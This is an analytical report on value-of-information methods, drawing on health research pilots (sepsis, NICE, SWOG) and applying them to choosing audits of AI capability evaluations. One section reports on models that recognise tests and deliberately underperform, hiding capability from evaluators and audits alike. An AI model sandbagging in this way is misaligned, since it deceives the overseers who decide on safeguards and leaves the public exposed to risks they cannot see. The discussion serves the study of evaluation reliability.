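In severe sepsis, the body damages its own organs in reacting to an infection. Since the 1980s, some doctors have proposed treating the condition with intravenous immunoglobulin, which consists of antibodies from donated blood. Most trials of the treatment were small, and their results disagreed. Before paying for a large trial, Britain's Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, which funds research for the health service, asked researchers to estimate how much the trial would be worth.

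Soares, Welton and colleagues (2014), in *Intravenous immunoglobulin for severe sepsis and septic shock*, combined the results of 17 earlier trials. They could not tell why the results differed, so they repeated the calculation under five sets of assumptions.

| Assumption about the earlier trials | EVPI per patient | ENBS of the best new trial | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect depends on how many days treatment lasts | £1,377 | £137 million | 1,900 |
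| The differences have no known explanation | £3,563 | £687 million | 1,200 |
| Poorly conducted trials gave different results | £4,791 | £1,011 million | 800 |
| Small trials gave different results; estimate for a trial as large as the biggest one | £3,146 | £606 million | 900 |
| Small trials gave different results; estimate for an infinitely large trial | £2,113 | £365 million | 800 |

The first assumption fitted the data best, but the clinical advisers saw no medical reason for it. Under the last assumption, immunoglobulin looked more likely to increase deaths than to reduce them. The choice of assumption changed the ENBS more than sevenfold, but a large trial looked well worth its cost in every case.

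Soares and colleagues still advised the programme not to start with a large trial. Nobody knew the right dose or how long treatment should last, so a large trial could have wasted money testing the wrong regimen. They recommended studying how immunoglobulin works in sepsis, then running smaller studies to find a dose. They also suggested estimating survivors' long-term costs from existing patient records, which would be much cheaper than running a trial. The large trial does not appear to have gone ahead.

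A positive ENBS shows that a study is worth more than no study, but a better-designed study next year may be worth even more. The sepsis calculation did not put a value on waiting, so Soares and colleagues had to use judgement. An AI developer could face the same choice with an expensive elicitation effort. If nobody yet knows which tools help the model, a few days of small experiments should probably come first.

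### Pilots in Britain and the United States

Three health organisations have tried the method on sets of real research questions.

| | HTA programme (UK) | NICE (UK) | SWOG (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What analysts valued | Research on 4 topics | Research arising from 6 appraisals | 9 proposed cancer trials |
| Time needed | About 6 weeks of work per topic, spread over 10 to 12 weeks | 4 weeks for the first results, mostly using existing models | Less than a week per proposal |
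| Funding decisions changed | Possibly one | None reported | None |

The HTA programme's expert panels normally chose research topics with the help of a "vignette", a short summary of the medical problem and the evidence. In *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues, 2004), economists also gave the panels value-of-information results.

One topic was manual chest physiotherapy for adults with chronic lung disease. An earlier review had found too little evidence to say whether it worked, but the EVPI was zero because the decision not to offer the therapy was practically certain. On the available evidence, even the best technique cost more than £230,000 per QALY, far above the pilot's £30,000 limit. Massage for children with asthma also had weak evidence, but the decision was much closer and the EVPI was over £14 million.

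The panels were not very impressed by the analysis. Nine of the 21 members who gave feedback chose the lowest possible mark for how much it had contributed to their decision. More of them thought the approach could help in future. The programme's staff believed the analysis had helped change one panel's mind, but thought the panel might simply have examined the question more carefully than usual. The researchers who worked with SWOG later wrote, in a summary of the British pilots, that the results had no effect on decisions.

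The programme produced about 45 vignettes a year. Analysing all of them would have taken about 270 weeks of work, which is five or six researchers working full time. Claxton and colleagues therefore suggested analysing only some topics.

The NICE pilot was faster because nearly all the appraisals came with a model that analysts could reuse. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005), in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, found EVPIs ranging from £2.8 million, for a new way of processing cervical screening samples, to £865 million, for drugs that prevent further strokes. The original appraisal had recommended more research on the screening method, but the pilot suggested this research should not be a priority. Deciding which treatments to compare, combining different kinds of evidence and describing its uncertainty were all harder than the value-of-information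 step itself.

NICE could recommend research but could not commission it. In *Value of information analysis*, a set of slides on the British experience, Claxton says NICE's recommendations had little influence on the bodies that commissioned research. The slides describe the method as "a cool but unfamiliar solution" for people who "didn't think they had a problem". But they also list some analyses that informed funding decisions, including one used in commissioning a very large trial on group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can kill newborn babies.

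SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials, provided a more direct test. Bennette, Veenstra and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Evaluation of an Approach to Using Value of Information Analyses*, developed a process quick enough for SWOG's meetings. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, then used it on nine proposals. SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, saw the estimated value of the trial, and scored the proposal again.

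The average score changed for eight of the nine proposals, worsening for seven. No proposal moved between approval and rejection. Carlson and colleagues found no relationship between a trial's estimated value and how far its score moved. The most valuable proposal, a trial for cancers whose original site is unknown, had an estimated value of $16.4 billion, nearly seven times the next highest. It had the worst score before the committee saw that figure, and its score did not change afterwards.

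The committee may also have changed some scores simply because it was considering the proposals a second time. The study had no comparison group that rescored the proposals without seeing the estimates.

### What users found hard

The cancer researchers objected to how expensive drugs affected SWOG's estimates. Several trials had negative values, as low as −$2.1 billion, because the health gains were worth less than the extra treatment spending that would follow. That can happen if doctors would adopt an effective drug whatever it cost. A health system free to refuse overpriced drugs could never lose more than the cost of the trial. The researchers argued that drug prices were outside their control and could change, so Carlson and colleagues added a second estimate that left out treatment costs. By that measure, all nine trials had positive values.

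Others complained that trials for rare cancers could never compete with trials for common ones. The team responded by showing the value per patient as well as for the whole population.

The experts also had trouble saying how uncertain they were about a treatment. The people proposing a trial were likely to be too optimistic, so the team surveyed the whole committee for that disease and showed its members how often past cancer trials had succeeded. An AI developer could similarly ask people who did not build an evaluation how likely it is to be flawed, and show them the results of past audits.

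By the end of the project, half of the 12 committee members surveyed thought the estimates had helped them, and 8% thought the estimates had hindered them. Of those surveyed, 42% favoured making the estimates a permanent part of the process, 41% were neutral and 17% were against it. PCORI, the American research funder that paid for the project, notes that the committee's changing membership made it hard to tell whether opinions had shifted.

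Glynn (2019), in *Practical Methods to Support Research Prioritisation Decisions*, groups the obstacles to using the method that the wider literature reports under staff, time, computing power and unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity perpetuates itself, because decision-makers who don't know the method don't use it and so don't get to know it. Glynn adds that academics have put much of their effort into technical refinements instead of explaining the basic idea.

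Funding rules can also discourage researchers from using the method. Heath and colleagues point out that if researchers win a grant for a trial and then calculate that a smaller trial or a different study would be better, they may have to return the money. Evaluation teams could have the same problem if they agree on a fixed programme of audits before calculating which ones are worthwhile.

### Guidance and formal requirements

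In 2020, a task force set up by ISPOR, the main professional society for health economics research, published two reports on good practice. Elisabeth Fenwick led the introduction for decision-makers, and Claire Rothery led the report on methods. Their main recommendations for analysts were to:

- define the decision and include every relevant option;
- give each uncertain input a probability distribution, and account for inputs that tend to vary together;
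- describe doubts about the structure of the model, and include them in the calculation where possible;
- use EVPI to see whether research could be worthwhile at all, EVPPI to find out what to study, and EVSI and ENBS to choose a design;
- state how many people the decision affects and for how long the results will be useful;
- count the full cost of the research, including benefits that patients lose while it goes on.

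The sepsis analysis supports the third recommendation, since a team that had tried only the best-fitting assumption would have reported the lowest of the five values. CHEERS-VOI, a reporting checklist for this kind of study, has been available since 2023, and Vervaart and colleagues completed it for PRECIOUS.

Few health systems require value-of-information analysis. According to Claxton's slides, NICE's guidance in 2004 and 2008 required companies to simulate the uncertainty in their cost-effectiveness estimates but only recommended calculating the value of information. The Dutch guideline for economic evaluations has made that calculation a standard part of an assessment since 2016. Analysts must therefore report how much research could be worth, but nobody has to fund it. In a review of ways to set research priorities, Andronis found that funders were not formally using either this method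 or its main alternative, which estimates the likely payback from a study.

A more recent guideline uses the method to decide when to stop testing. Trial Forge, a project to make clinical trials more efficient, advises researchers on whether to keep testing a way of running trials, such as a technique for recruiting patients. Its first five criteria would hardly ever have led anyone to stop, because the evidence was always thin. In January 2026, *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* therefore added a sixth criterion based on the value of information. Evaluation teams need a similar rule because nearly every AI test has a flaw that nobody has fully investigated.

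### Rapid methods

The full calculation usually starts with a detailed model of the disease, which can take months to build. Several groups have looked for ways to do without one.

*Minimal Modeling Approaches to Value of Information Analysis for Health Research* (Meltzer, Hoomans and colleagues, 2011) proposed estimating the value of further research directly from existing trials. If a trial has already compared all the options and followed patients until they recovered or died, the analyst can resample its patients thousands of times and see how often the best option changes, and by how much. If the treatments affect only quality of life, a shorter trial and a simple survival model may be enough. But many research proposals concern questions that no good trial has addressed.

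That was the case at SWOG, so Bennette, Carlson and their colleagues built a small model for each proposal. Patients in the model were in one of three states: alive before reaching the outcome the trial would measure (such as the cancer getting worse), alive after reaching it, or dead. The team took most of the numbers from the proposal and asked the lead investigator to check them. This approach cut the time per analysis from several months to less than a week. It worked partly because different cancers follow a similar course. A funder that covers every kind of disease would need many different model templates.

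A third approach, which Claxton and others developed at the University of York, starts from the main outcome of the proposed study, whatever the disease. The analyst estimates how uncertain the treatment's effect on that outcome is, and accounts for costs and side effects with a "minimum clinical difference", the smallest improvement that would justify using the treatment.

Glynn tested the method on old proposals to the HTA programme. One concerned whether doctors should give anti-clotting drugs early or late after a head injury. Early treatment looked slightly better, with about 123 more good recoveries a year in Britain, but it could plausibly have been much better or much worse. If early treatment had to raise the recovery rate by at least half a percentage point to justify its drawbacks, subtracting that requirement would leave a net gain of 79 recoveries a year, so early treatment would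 still be the better choice. If the requirement were above 1.4 points, late treatment would be better. Research is worth most when the requirement is exactly 1.4 points, because the two options are then equally good.

The first version of the method suited only two of the six proposals Glynn received, so Glynn extended it to cover survival times, continuous measures such as memory scores, and small feasibility studies. Glynn also built a free online tool called RANE that does the calculations. *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence* (2024) applies it to a proposed study of rehabilitation for shoulder pain. The researchers included the results in their application for public funding, which succeeded, though the funder may well have approved it anyway.

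The cyberattack example is already about as simple as the York method. It has one outcome (the percentage of tasks solved), one required level (the 50% threshold) and one value for each point of capability. A developer could set up such a calculation in a spreadsheet and would need to spend most of its time on the discrepancy terms.

### What carries over to evaluation audits

The basic procedure is easy to apply to AI evaluations, and the experience of NICE and SWOG suggests building the decision model early and reusing it. Six weeks would be too long for many AI releases, but a developer that already had a decision model would mainly have to update the margin and the list of flaws.

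The most important difference between these trials and AI audits is the number of decisions they affect. A trial like the one proposed after PRECIOUS would affect more than 15,000 Dutch patients a year, so even a small gain per patient adds up to far more than the trial costs. If the benefit were only a tenth of the estimate, the best five-year trial would still be worth more than four times its cost of about €5 million. The value of an audit is often much closer to its cost. In the cyberattack example, checking 150 tasks costs $75,000 and is worth $88,000 for the current release, so it would not be worthwhile if its value were 15% lower. The elicitation effort would still be worth its cost if its value were halved.

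A single AI release can affect millions of people, so an audit that informs only one decision may be very valuable. But with few decisions, it is hard to learn whether the estimates are accurate. Cancer researchers can look up how often trials have succeeded over past decades. Developers have some records of how often tests contain errors, but very few of how often correcting an error changed a deployment decision, and even fewer of the harm that followed when an error went uncorrected.

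Health economists also have an agreed unit, the QALY. Dutch analysts value a QALY at €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 depending on how severe the disease is, and stroke patients like those in PRECIOUS fall into the middle group. Vervaart and colleagues tried all three values and found the same treatment came out best each time. AI developers have no such figures, but they can try several values of their own and see whether the same audits still rank highest. They can also expect disagreement, since the investigators at SWOG disagreed about which costs to count even though they had QALYs and a standard price for them.

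In health, the organisation that pays for research is usually separate from the company selling the treatment. The HTA programme has no product to protect, so it has little reason to avoid a study that might produce an unwelcome result. AI developers, by contrast, often choose and pay for the audits of their own evaluations. Unlike NICE, they can order the work they need themselves, and they may have the results within days. But they may undervalue audits that mainly protect the public, and a public funder that paid for these audits would need developers to share their margins and their lists of suspected flaws.

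## Where the calculation misleads

A developer can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose the wrong audits. The people who supply the numbers may be overconfident, forget something or want a particular answer. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An unlikely catastrophe may be so harmful that it dominates the calculation.

### Overconfident estimates

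An audit is worth running only if its finding could surprise the developer. If experts give a range that is too narrow, the calculation leaves out surprises that could well happen, and the audit looks worthless. In the running example, the result depends heavily on the sd of the wrong-tests error, which the experts put at 4 points:

| sd of the wrong-tests error | Value of learning it exactly, per year | Value of checking 150 tasks, per year | Value of the check minus its $75,000 cost |
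|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | $4,000 | About $2 | −$75,000 |
| 4 points | $202,000 | $88,000 | +$13,000 |
| 8 points | $1.3 million | $1.14 million | +$1.07 million |

A team that settled on 2 points would drop the check. If the right figure was 8, the team would give up more than $1 million a year to save $75,000.

A wider range of possible errors makes an audit valuable only if some of those errors would change the decision. If the standard deviation of the contamination error doubles from 2 to 4 points, the formula gives the audit a value of $202,000. The audit is still worth nothing, because only an error that lowered the score would change the decision, and leaked answers can't have lowered it.

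If a developer can't choose between 2, 4 and 8 points for the wrong-tests error, using the middle figure understates the EVPPI. Giving each figure an equal chance puts the EVPPI at about $500,000, two and a half times its value at 4 points, because the large errors raise it so much.

Many safety engineers distrust numbers of this kind. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of methods that express confidence in a case as a number. Only two had used such a method on a real system, and one of them was the only interviewee with a clearly positive view.

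Some doubted that experts can turn what they know into reliable numbers. Others worried about defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator, or argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", since people unfamiliar with the method might trust it. The amount of work also put them off. One method requires four numbers for each piece of evidence and three more for each claim above it, and a large industrial case can have about 500 claims and pieces of evidence.

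The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional contacts, and most were judging methods they had never seriously used. Those methods also estimate whether a system is safe, while an audit ranking only helps people decide what to check next, so nobody has to defend it as proof of safety. But the complaint about unreliable inputs applies fully to audit rankings.

A team that chooses audits by instinct relies on the same judgements without writing them down, which makes overconfidence harder to notice. If an audit looks worthless at the experts' standard deviation but valuable at twice that, the developer should question the experts again or run a quick screen before dropping it. Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing the experts with a panel of language models so that outsiders can reproduce the estimates. That would help with disputes over who chose the numbers, but a reproducible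 estimate can still be overconfident.

### Flaws that nobody listed

A flaw that isn't on the list has no discrepancy term, so the calculation assigns no value to finding it. The people who know a test best may be poorly suited to completing the list. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* attributes many faults to specialists who took essential context for granted when they wrote the tasks, and its AI auditor found problems that the benchmarks' creators had missed.

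Diemert and colleagues interviewed a practitioner whose organisation had produced a safety case for every release of its product. When the organisation's staff first searched deliberately for reasons to doubt the case, they found about 25 problems that nobody had seen before, including about 12 that they could not easily fix.

The developer should therefore reserve part of the audit budget for checks that don't target any listed flaw. To estimate how much, it can add a term to the running example for unlisted errors, with a mean of zero and an sd of, say, 4 points. This raises the overall sd from 8.1 to 9 points and the EVPI from $1.32 million to $1.63 million. An open-ended search that removed half of this term's variance would be worth only about $44,000 a year on its own, but it would add about $190,000 to the value of the elicitation effort.

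The 4 points are invented, and a large enough invented term would justify any amount of exploring. But leaving the term out sets it at zero, which is harder to believe. After a few audits, the developer can base the figure on how much of the total correction came from flaws that weren't on the list.

Part of the reserve could be used to pay experts to read randomly chosen tasks without looking for any particular flaw. Reading fifty tasks would cost $25,000. If the experts found nothing new, that would suggest that unlisted flaws they can recognise are rare.

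Reading tasks one by one is unlikely to uncover a mistake in how the testers chose the tasks or set up the model. To find such mistakes, Barrett and colleagues recommend a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that its safety case has failed and looks for the likeliest reason. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) suggest a "countercase", in which a different team tries to prove the opposite conclusion, which here is that the model is above the threshold.

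Several of the practitioners complained that a search for possible flaws has no clear stopping point. Including a term for unlisted errors in the calculation provides a rough one. The developer can shrink the term as searches find less, and stop when another search would take more work than it is worth.

### Searching in only one direction

As with OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, checking only the tasks that a model failed misses the points it didn't earn.

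Suppose the cyberattack grader wrongly failed the model on 9% of the tasks and wrongly passed it on 5%. The net correction of +4 points gives a best estimate of 46. A team that checked every failed task but no passed ones would add 9 points and estimate 51. The developer would then switch to stronger safeguards, at an expected cost of $4 million a year. Checking only suspicious successes would lead to the opposite mistake, which is more dangerous for the public because the model would look less capable than it is.

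If nearly all of an audit's corrections move scores in the same direction, the developer should ask how the auditors chose what to look at and how they defined a flaw. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing*, removing flagged tasks raised average scores on both Terminal-Bench 2 and SWE-bench Verified. But the study gives its highest severity rating only to flaws that make a task unsolvable. A grader that accepts wrong answers makes a task easier, so it doesn't fit that definition well, and removing the tasks with the highest rating will tend to raise scores.

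The usual remedy is to sample both the tasks the model passed and the tasks it failed, then weight the results. If the grader wrongly fails the model on 4% of all tasks and wrongly passes it on 1%, and the reviewers make no mistakes, the estimate is most precise when about 45 of 150 checks are on tasks the model passed.

A one-sided search can still be a sensible way to start. The developer currently favours standard safeguards, so only an upward correction could change its choice. If checking every failed task gives a correction of +4, the estimate is at most 46, and the developer can stop because errors among the passed tasks could only lower it. If the correction is +9, the developer should check the passed tasks before tightening the safeguards.

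### Auditors who want a particular answer

An auditor who reports every finding honestly can still influence the decision by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both think there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty, so without further evidence the judge acquits. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time.

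The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three sevenths of the innocent. It produces incriminating evidence 60% of the time, and the defendant is guilty in exactly half of those cases, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, because the evidence justifies it.

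The investigation is worth nothing to her, because she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time with it, the same as if she always acquitted.

The same thing can happen in the two-state example. There, the model has a 20% chance of being above the threshold, and the decision-maker holds it back unless an audit lowers that chance to 1 in 11. Suppose someone who wants the model released designs the audit. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such models.

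| Audit | Models deployed | Dangerous models deployed | Expected loss per model | Value to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | – |
| The earlier imperfect audit | 760 | 40 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| One designed to get models released | 880 | 80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Perfect | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The designed audit never flags a safe model and catches 60% of dangerous ones, which could look respectable in a report. Its weakness appears only when someone calculates its value using the decision-maker's losses. The method can therefore reveal the weakness of such audits, provided that the decision-maker does the calculation and knows the true error rates.

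If the decision-maker already favours release, a developer who also wants release gains nothing from an audit, because a finding could only turn the decision against release. In the running example, a team that wanted standard safeguards would prefer not to investigate elicitation at all. The warning sign is then a missing audit, which is harder to notice than a biased one.

Outside auditors are a partial answer, but many depend on the companies they examine. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes an interviewee saying that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

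This has started to change. In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions would give evaluators control over what they publish, and bar them from other significant business with the companies and from pay that depends on their findings. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give assessors the same access as employees.

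Independent evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public responses to 179 outside findings of significant risk. For 154 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

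Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the remaining 14% is not the probability that a company acts on a finding. If it were, the elicitation effort would be worth about $58,000 a year instead of $415,000, and would not cover its cost.

The most direct remedy is to let whoever bears the risk of a wrong decision, or a regulator acting for them, choose the audits from the full list of suspected flaws. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies, governments and donors share the cost of outside auditors, so that no auditor depends on a single funder. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

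Barrett and colleagues would also bring in people to look for flaws in the developer's case. These challengers would be biased too, but in the opposite direction from the developer, like opposing lawyers in court.

### Models that recognise the test

If a model holds back during an evaluation because it recognises the test, it may hold back during the audit too. The two results then agree, so the audit appears to confirm the evaluation.

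Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model in the running example hid 15 points of capability in this way. That raises the best estimate by 1.5 points, to 46.5. Learning for certain whether the model had held back would be worth $1 million a year, since the estimate would rise to 60 if it had. But if the model would hold back again when engineers reran the tasks with better tools, the rerun would give the same result whether or not the model was hiding capability, so it would be worth nothing for detecting this flaw. The standard formulas don't account for this because they are based on the assumption that the audit's mistakes are independent of the test's.

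Developers should expect this to become more difficult. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a developer may release a model with too few safeguards if testers fail to notice it underperforming on purpose.

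Measuring how often a model recognises a test is only a first step. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during an audit of its behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

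cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A discrepancy term needs exactly those two facts. The 43% figure also comes from tests of conduct, so it doesn't show how many points a model might hide in a test of ability.

A useful audit has to be able to get a different result if the model is holding back. Auditors could remove clues that give the test away and see whether the score changes, or compare the score with the model's performance in ordinary use. They could also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes the test, which is why Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access. If none of these is possible, the developer should keep the term in its estimate and choose safeguards with that uncertainty in mind.

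### Rare catastrophes

The harm in the running example grows steadily with capability. Suppose standard safeguards would also add $10 billion a year in expected losses if the model's true capability were above 70%. The developer's estimates put the chance of that at about 1 in 1,000, so it adds about $9.6 million a year to the expected cost of standard safeguards. This outweighs their $5 million advantage, so stronger safeguards become the best choice before any audit. The EVPI rises from $1.3 million to about $6.3 million, because information could now let the developer use the cheaper safeguards.

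These figures depend on the upper tail of the distribution, which the developer knows least about. With the original estimates, a catastrophe would have to cost about $5.2 billion to reverse the choice of safeguards. If the overall standard deviation were 10 points instead of 8.1, the chance of a capability above 70% would be about 6 in 1,000, and a catastrophe costing $800 million would reverse the choice. The experts' ranges are too imprecise to distinguish between these two standard deviations.

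Sometimes nobody can sensibly estimate the loss either. Barrett and colleagues consider new kinds of cyberattack, which developers can't test for because nobody yet knows what they are. A developer that relies on monitoring after release would still have to judge how much harm an attack might do if the monitoring missed it. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, the ability to withstand harms that nobody predicted.

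Minimax regret is a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than the best option's would have been, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the developer considers capabilities from 29% to 61%, its current 95% range, the largest regret is $11 million a year for standard safeguards and $21 million for stronger ones, so it should choose standard safeguards. Extending the range to 75% includes the $10 billion loss, so it should then choose stronger ones. The choice depends on the range, and the rule doesn't help the developer set it. The rule is also a poor way to ration a budget, because with the wider range it would favour paying up to $21 million for a perfect audit with an expected value of $6.3 million.

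A precautionary rule might require stronger safeguards unless the chance of a capability above 70% is below 1 in 10,000. The current estimate puts that chance at about 1 in 1,000, so the safeguards would be required. Running the elicitation effort and checking 150 tasks would reduce the uncertainty enough to avoid them if the new best estimate was below about 49.8, which has a 79% chance of happening. Under this rule the two audits would be worth more than $5 million a year, compared with $668,000 in the original calculation, because they would probably spare the developer the cost of the safeguards.

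A probability of 1 in 10,000 taken from the far end of a normal curve deserves little trust, so the developer should repeat the calculation with a distribution that makes extreme values more likely. Defenders of expected value would add that a rule without probabilities lets whoever imagines the worst scenario control the budget. I think a precautionary limit works best for setting what a developer must show before release, and value of information works best for helping choose the audits most likely to show it at a reasonable cost.

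### Refuting every doubt or leaving some alone

Even if the developer avoided all these mistakes, some safety engineers would object to decision analysis because it leaves a doubt alone if resolving it would cost more than it is worth. Barrett and colleagues developed their scoring rule from Assurance 2.0, a method for building assurance cases. The method requires the team to search thoroughly for doubts and deal with every one it finds, and no credible doubt "that would change the conclusion" may remain. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will be left over, but require the team to examine them and make a conscious decision about them.

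The two approaches agree about contamination in the running example, since it can't change the choice of safeguards.

Decision analysis and Assurance 2.0 give different answers when a doubt could change the decision but is expensive to resolve. Suppose the price of checking 150 tasks rose from $75,000 to $120,000. The check is worth $88,000 for this release, so a decision analyst would skip it if it were the only audit available. But there is an 11% chance that the true size of the wrong-tests error would reverse the choice, so under Assurance 2.0 the team would have to investigate further or get someone to accept that risk openly.

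The case for the stricter standard is that the public would suffer most of the harm and can't check the developer's probabilities. A doubt may also seem safe to ignore only because an expert gave too narrow a range.

Money spent refuting one doubt can't be spent on another, and high confidence in a long argument is very hard to reach. To be 95% confident in the conclusion of a small, seven-part fragment of a safety case, Barrett and colleagues needed to be 99.3% confident in each part.

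Bloomfield and Rushby are less opposed to this kind of calculation than their main rule suggests. Their 2022 paper, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, accepts somewhat lower confidence for less critical systems in order to reduce the work. It generally advises against numerical estimates for evidence, but suggests trying exaggerated ones in an unfinished case, such as 95% for a strong claim and 5% for a weak one, to see where more work would matter most. Their 2024 paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, includes probability as one of four ways to judge a case, along with its logic, its response to challenges and its remaining risks.

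A developer could therefore record every doubt, as Assurance 2.0 requires, and use value of information to decide which to investigate first. For each doubt it left unresolved, it would record the estimated value and cost of resolving it, and who accepted the risk. It could also set a limit, such as a 5% chance that resolving the doubt would reverse a decision about severe harm. Above that limit, cost alone could not justify leaving the doubt unresolved.

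They would still disagree about where to set that limit. Someone who thinks a developer must prove a model safe before releasing it will set it low. Someone who thinks the developer should choose the option with the best expected outcome may see no need for a limit.

### Keeping a record of audit findings

Developers can find out whether their estimates are any good by writing down a prediction before each audit and comparing it with the result. In the running example, the predictions would be:

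| Audit | Expected finding | 90% range for the finding | Chance of changing the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | +2 points | −10 to +14 | 16% |
| Checking 150 tasks | +3 points | −5 to +11 | 6% |

These ranges are wider than the ones for the flaws because they include the audit's error. After the audit, the developer would add the actual finding, the full cost, any flaws that weren't on the list, and whether the decision changed.

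Ten audits are enough to reveal serious overconfidence. If a team is well calibrated, about nine of the ten findings should fall inside its 90% ranges, and six or fewer would do so only about 1% of the time. If the ranges are half as wide as they should be, about six findings should fall inside them. After a result like that, the developer could widen its ranges for the next round. Checking the predicted chances that an audit will change a decision would take dozens of audits, because few audits change one.

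*Automated Benchmark Auditing* offers a useful format for individual findings. Each entry gives the type of flaw, its severity, the files that show it, why it matters and a suggested fix. A developer would need to add the flaw's effect on the score and on the deployment decision.

The study also shows that an existing list of faults is an incomplete standard for judging an auditor. Only 58% of the AI auditor's findings on Terminal-Bench 2 fully matched faults that the maintainers had fixed. But when the researchers checked 11 findings on tasks outside the maintainers' list, they fully confirmed eight. A developer that counted every unmatched finding as a false alarm would have undervalued the auditor.

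A record of completed audits includes only those that looked worth running. If the developer always rejects a certain kind of audit, it will never learn whether it was right to. It could use part of the reserve for unlisted flaws to run an occasional rejected audit, chosen at random from those within its budget. If these audits change decisions more often than predicted, the developer should revise the estimates that led it to reject them.
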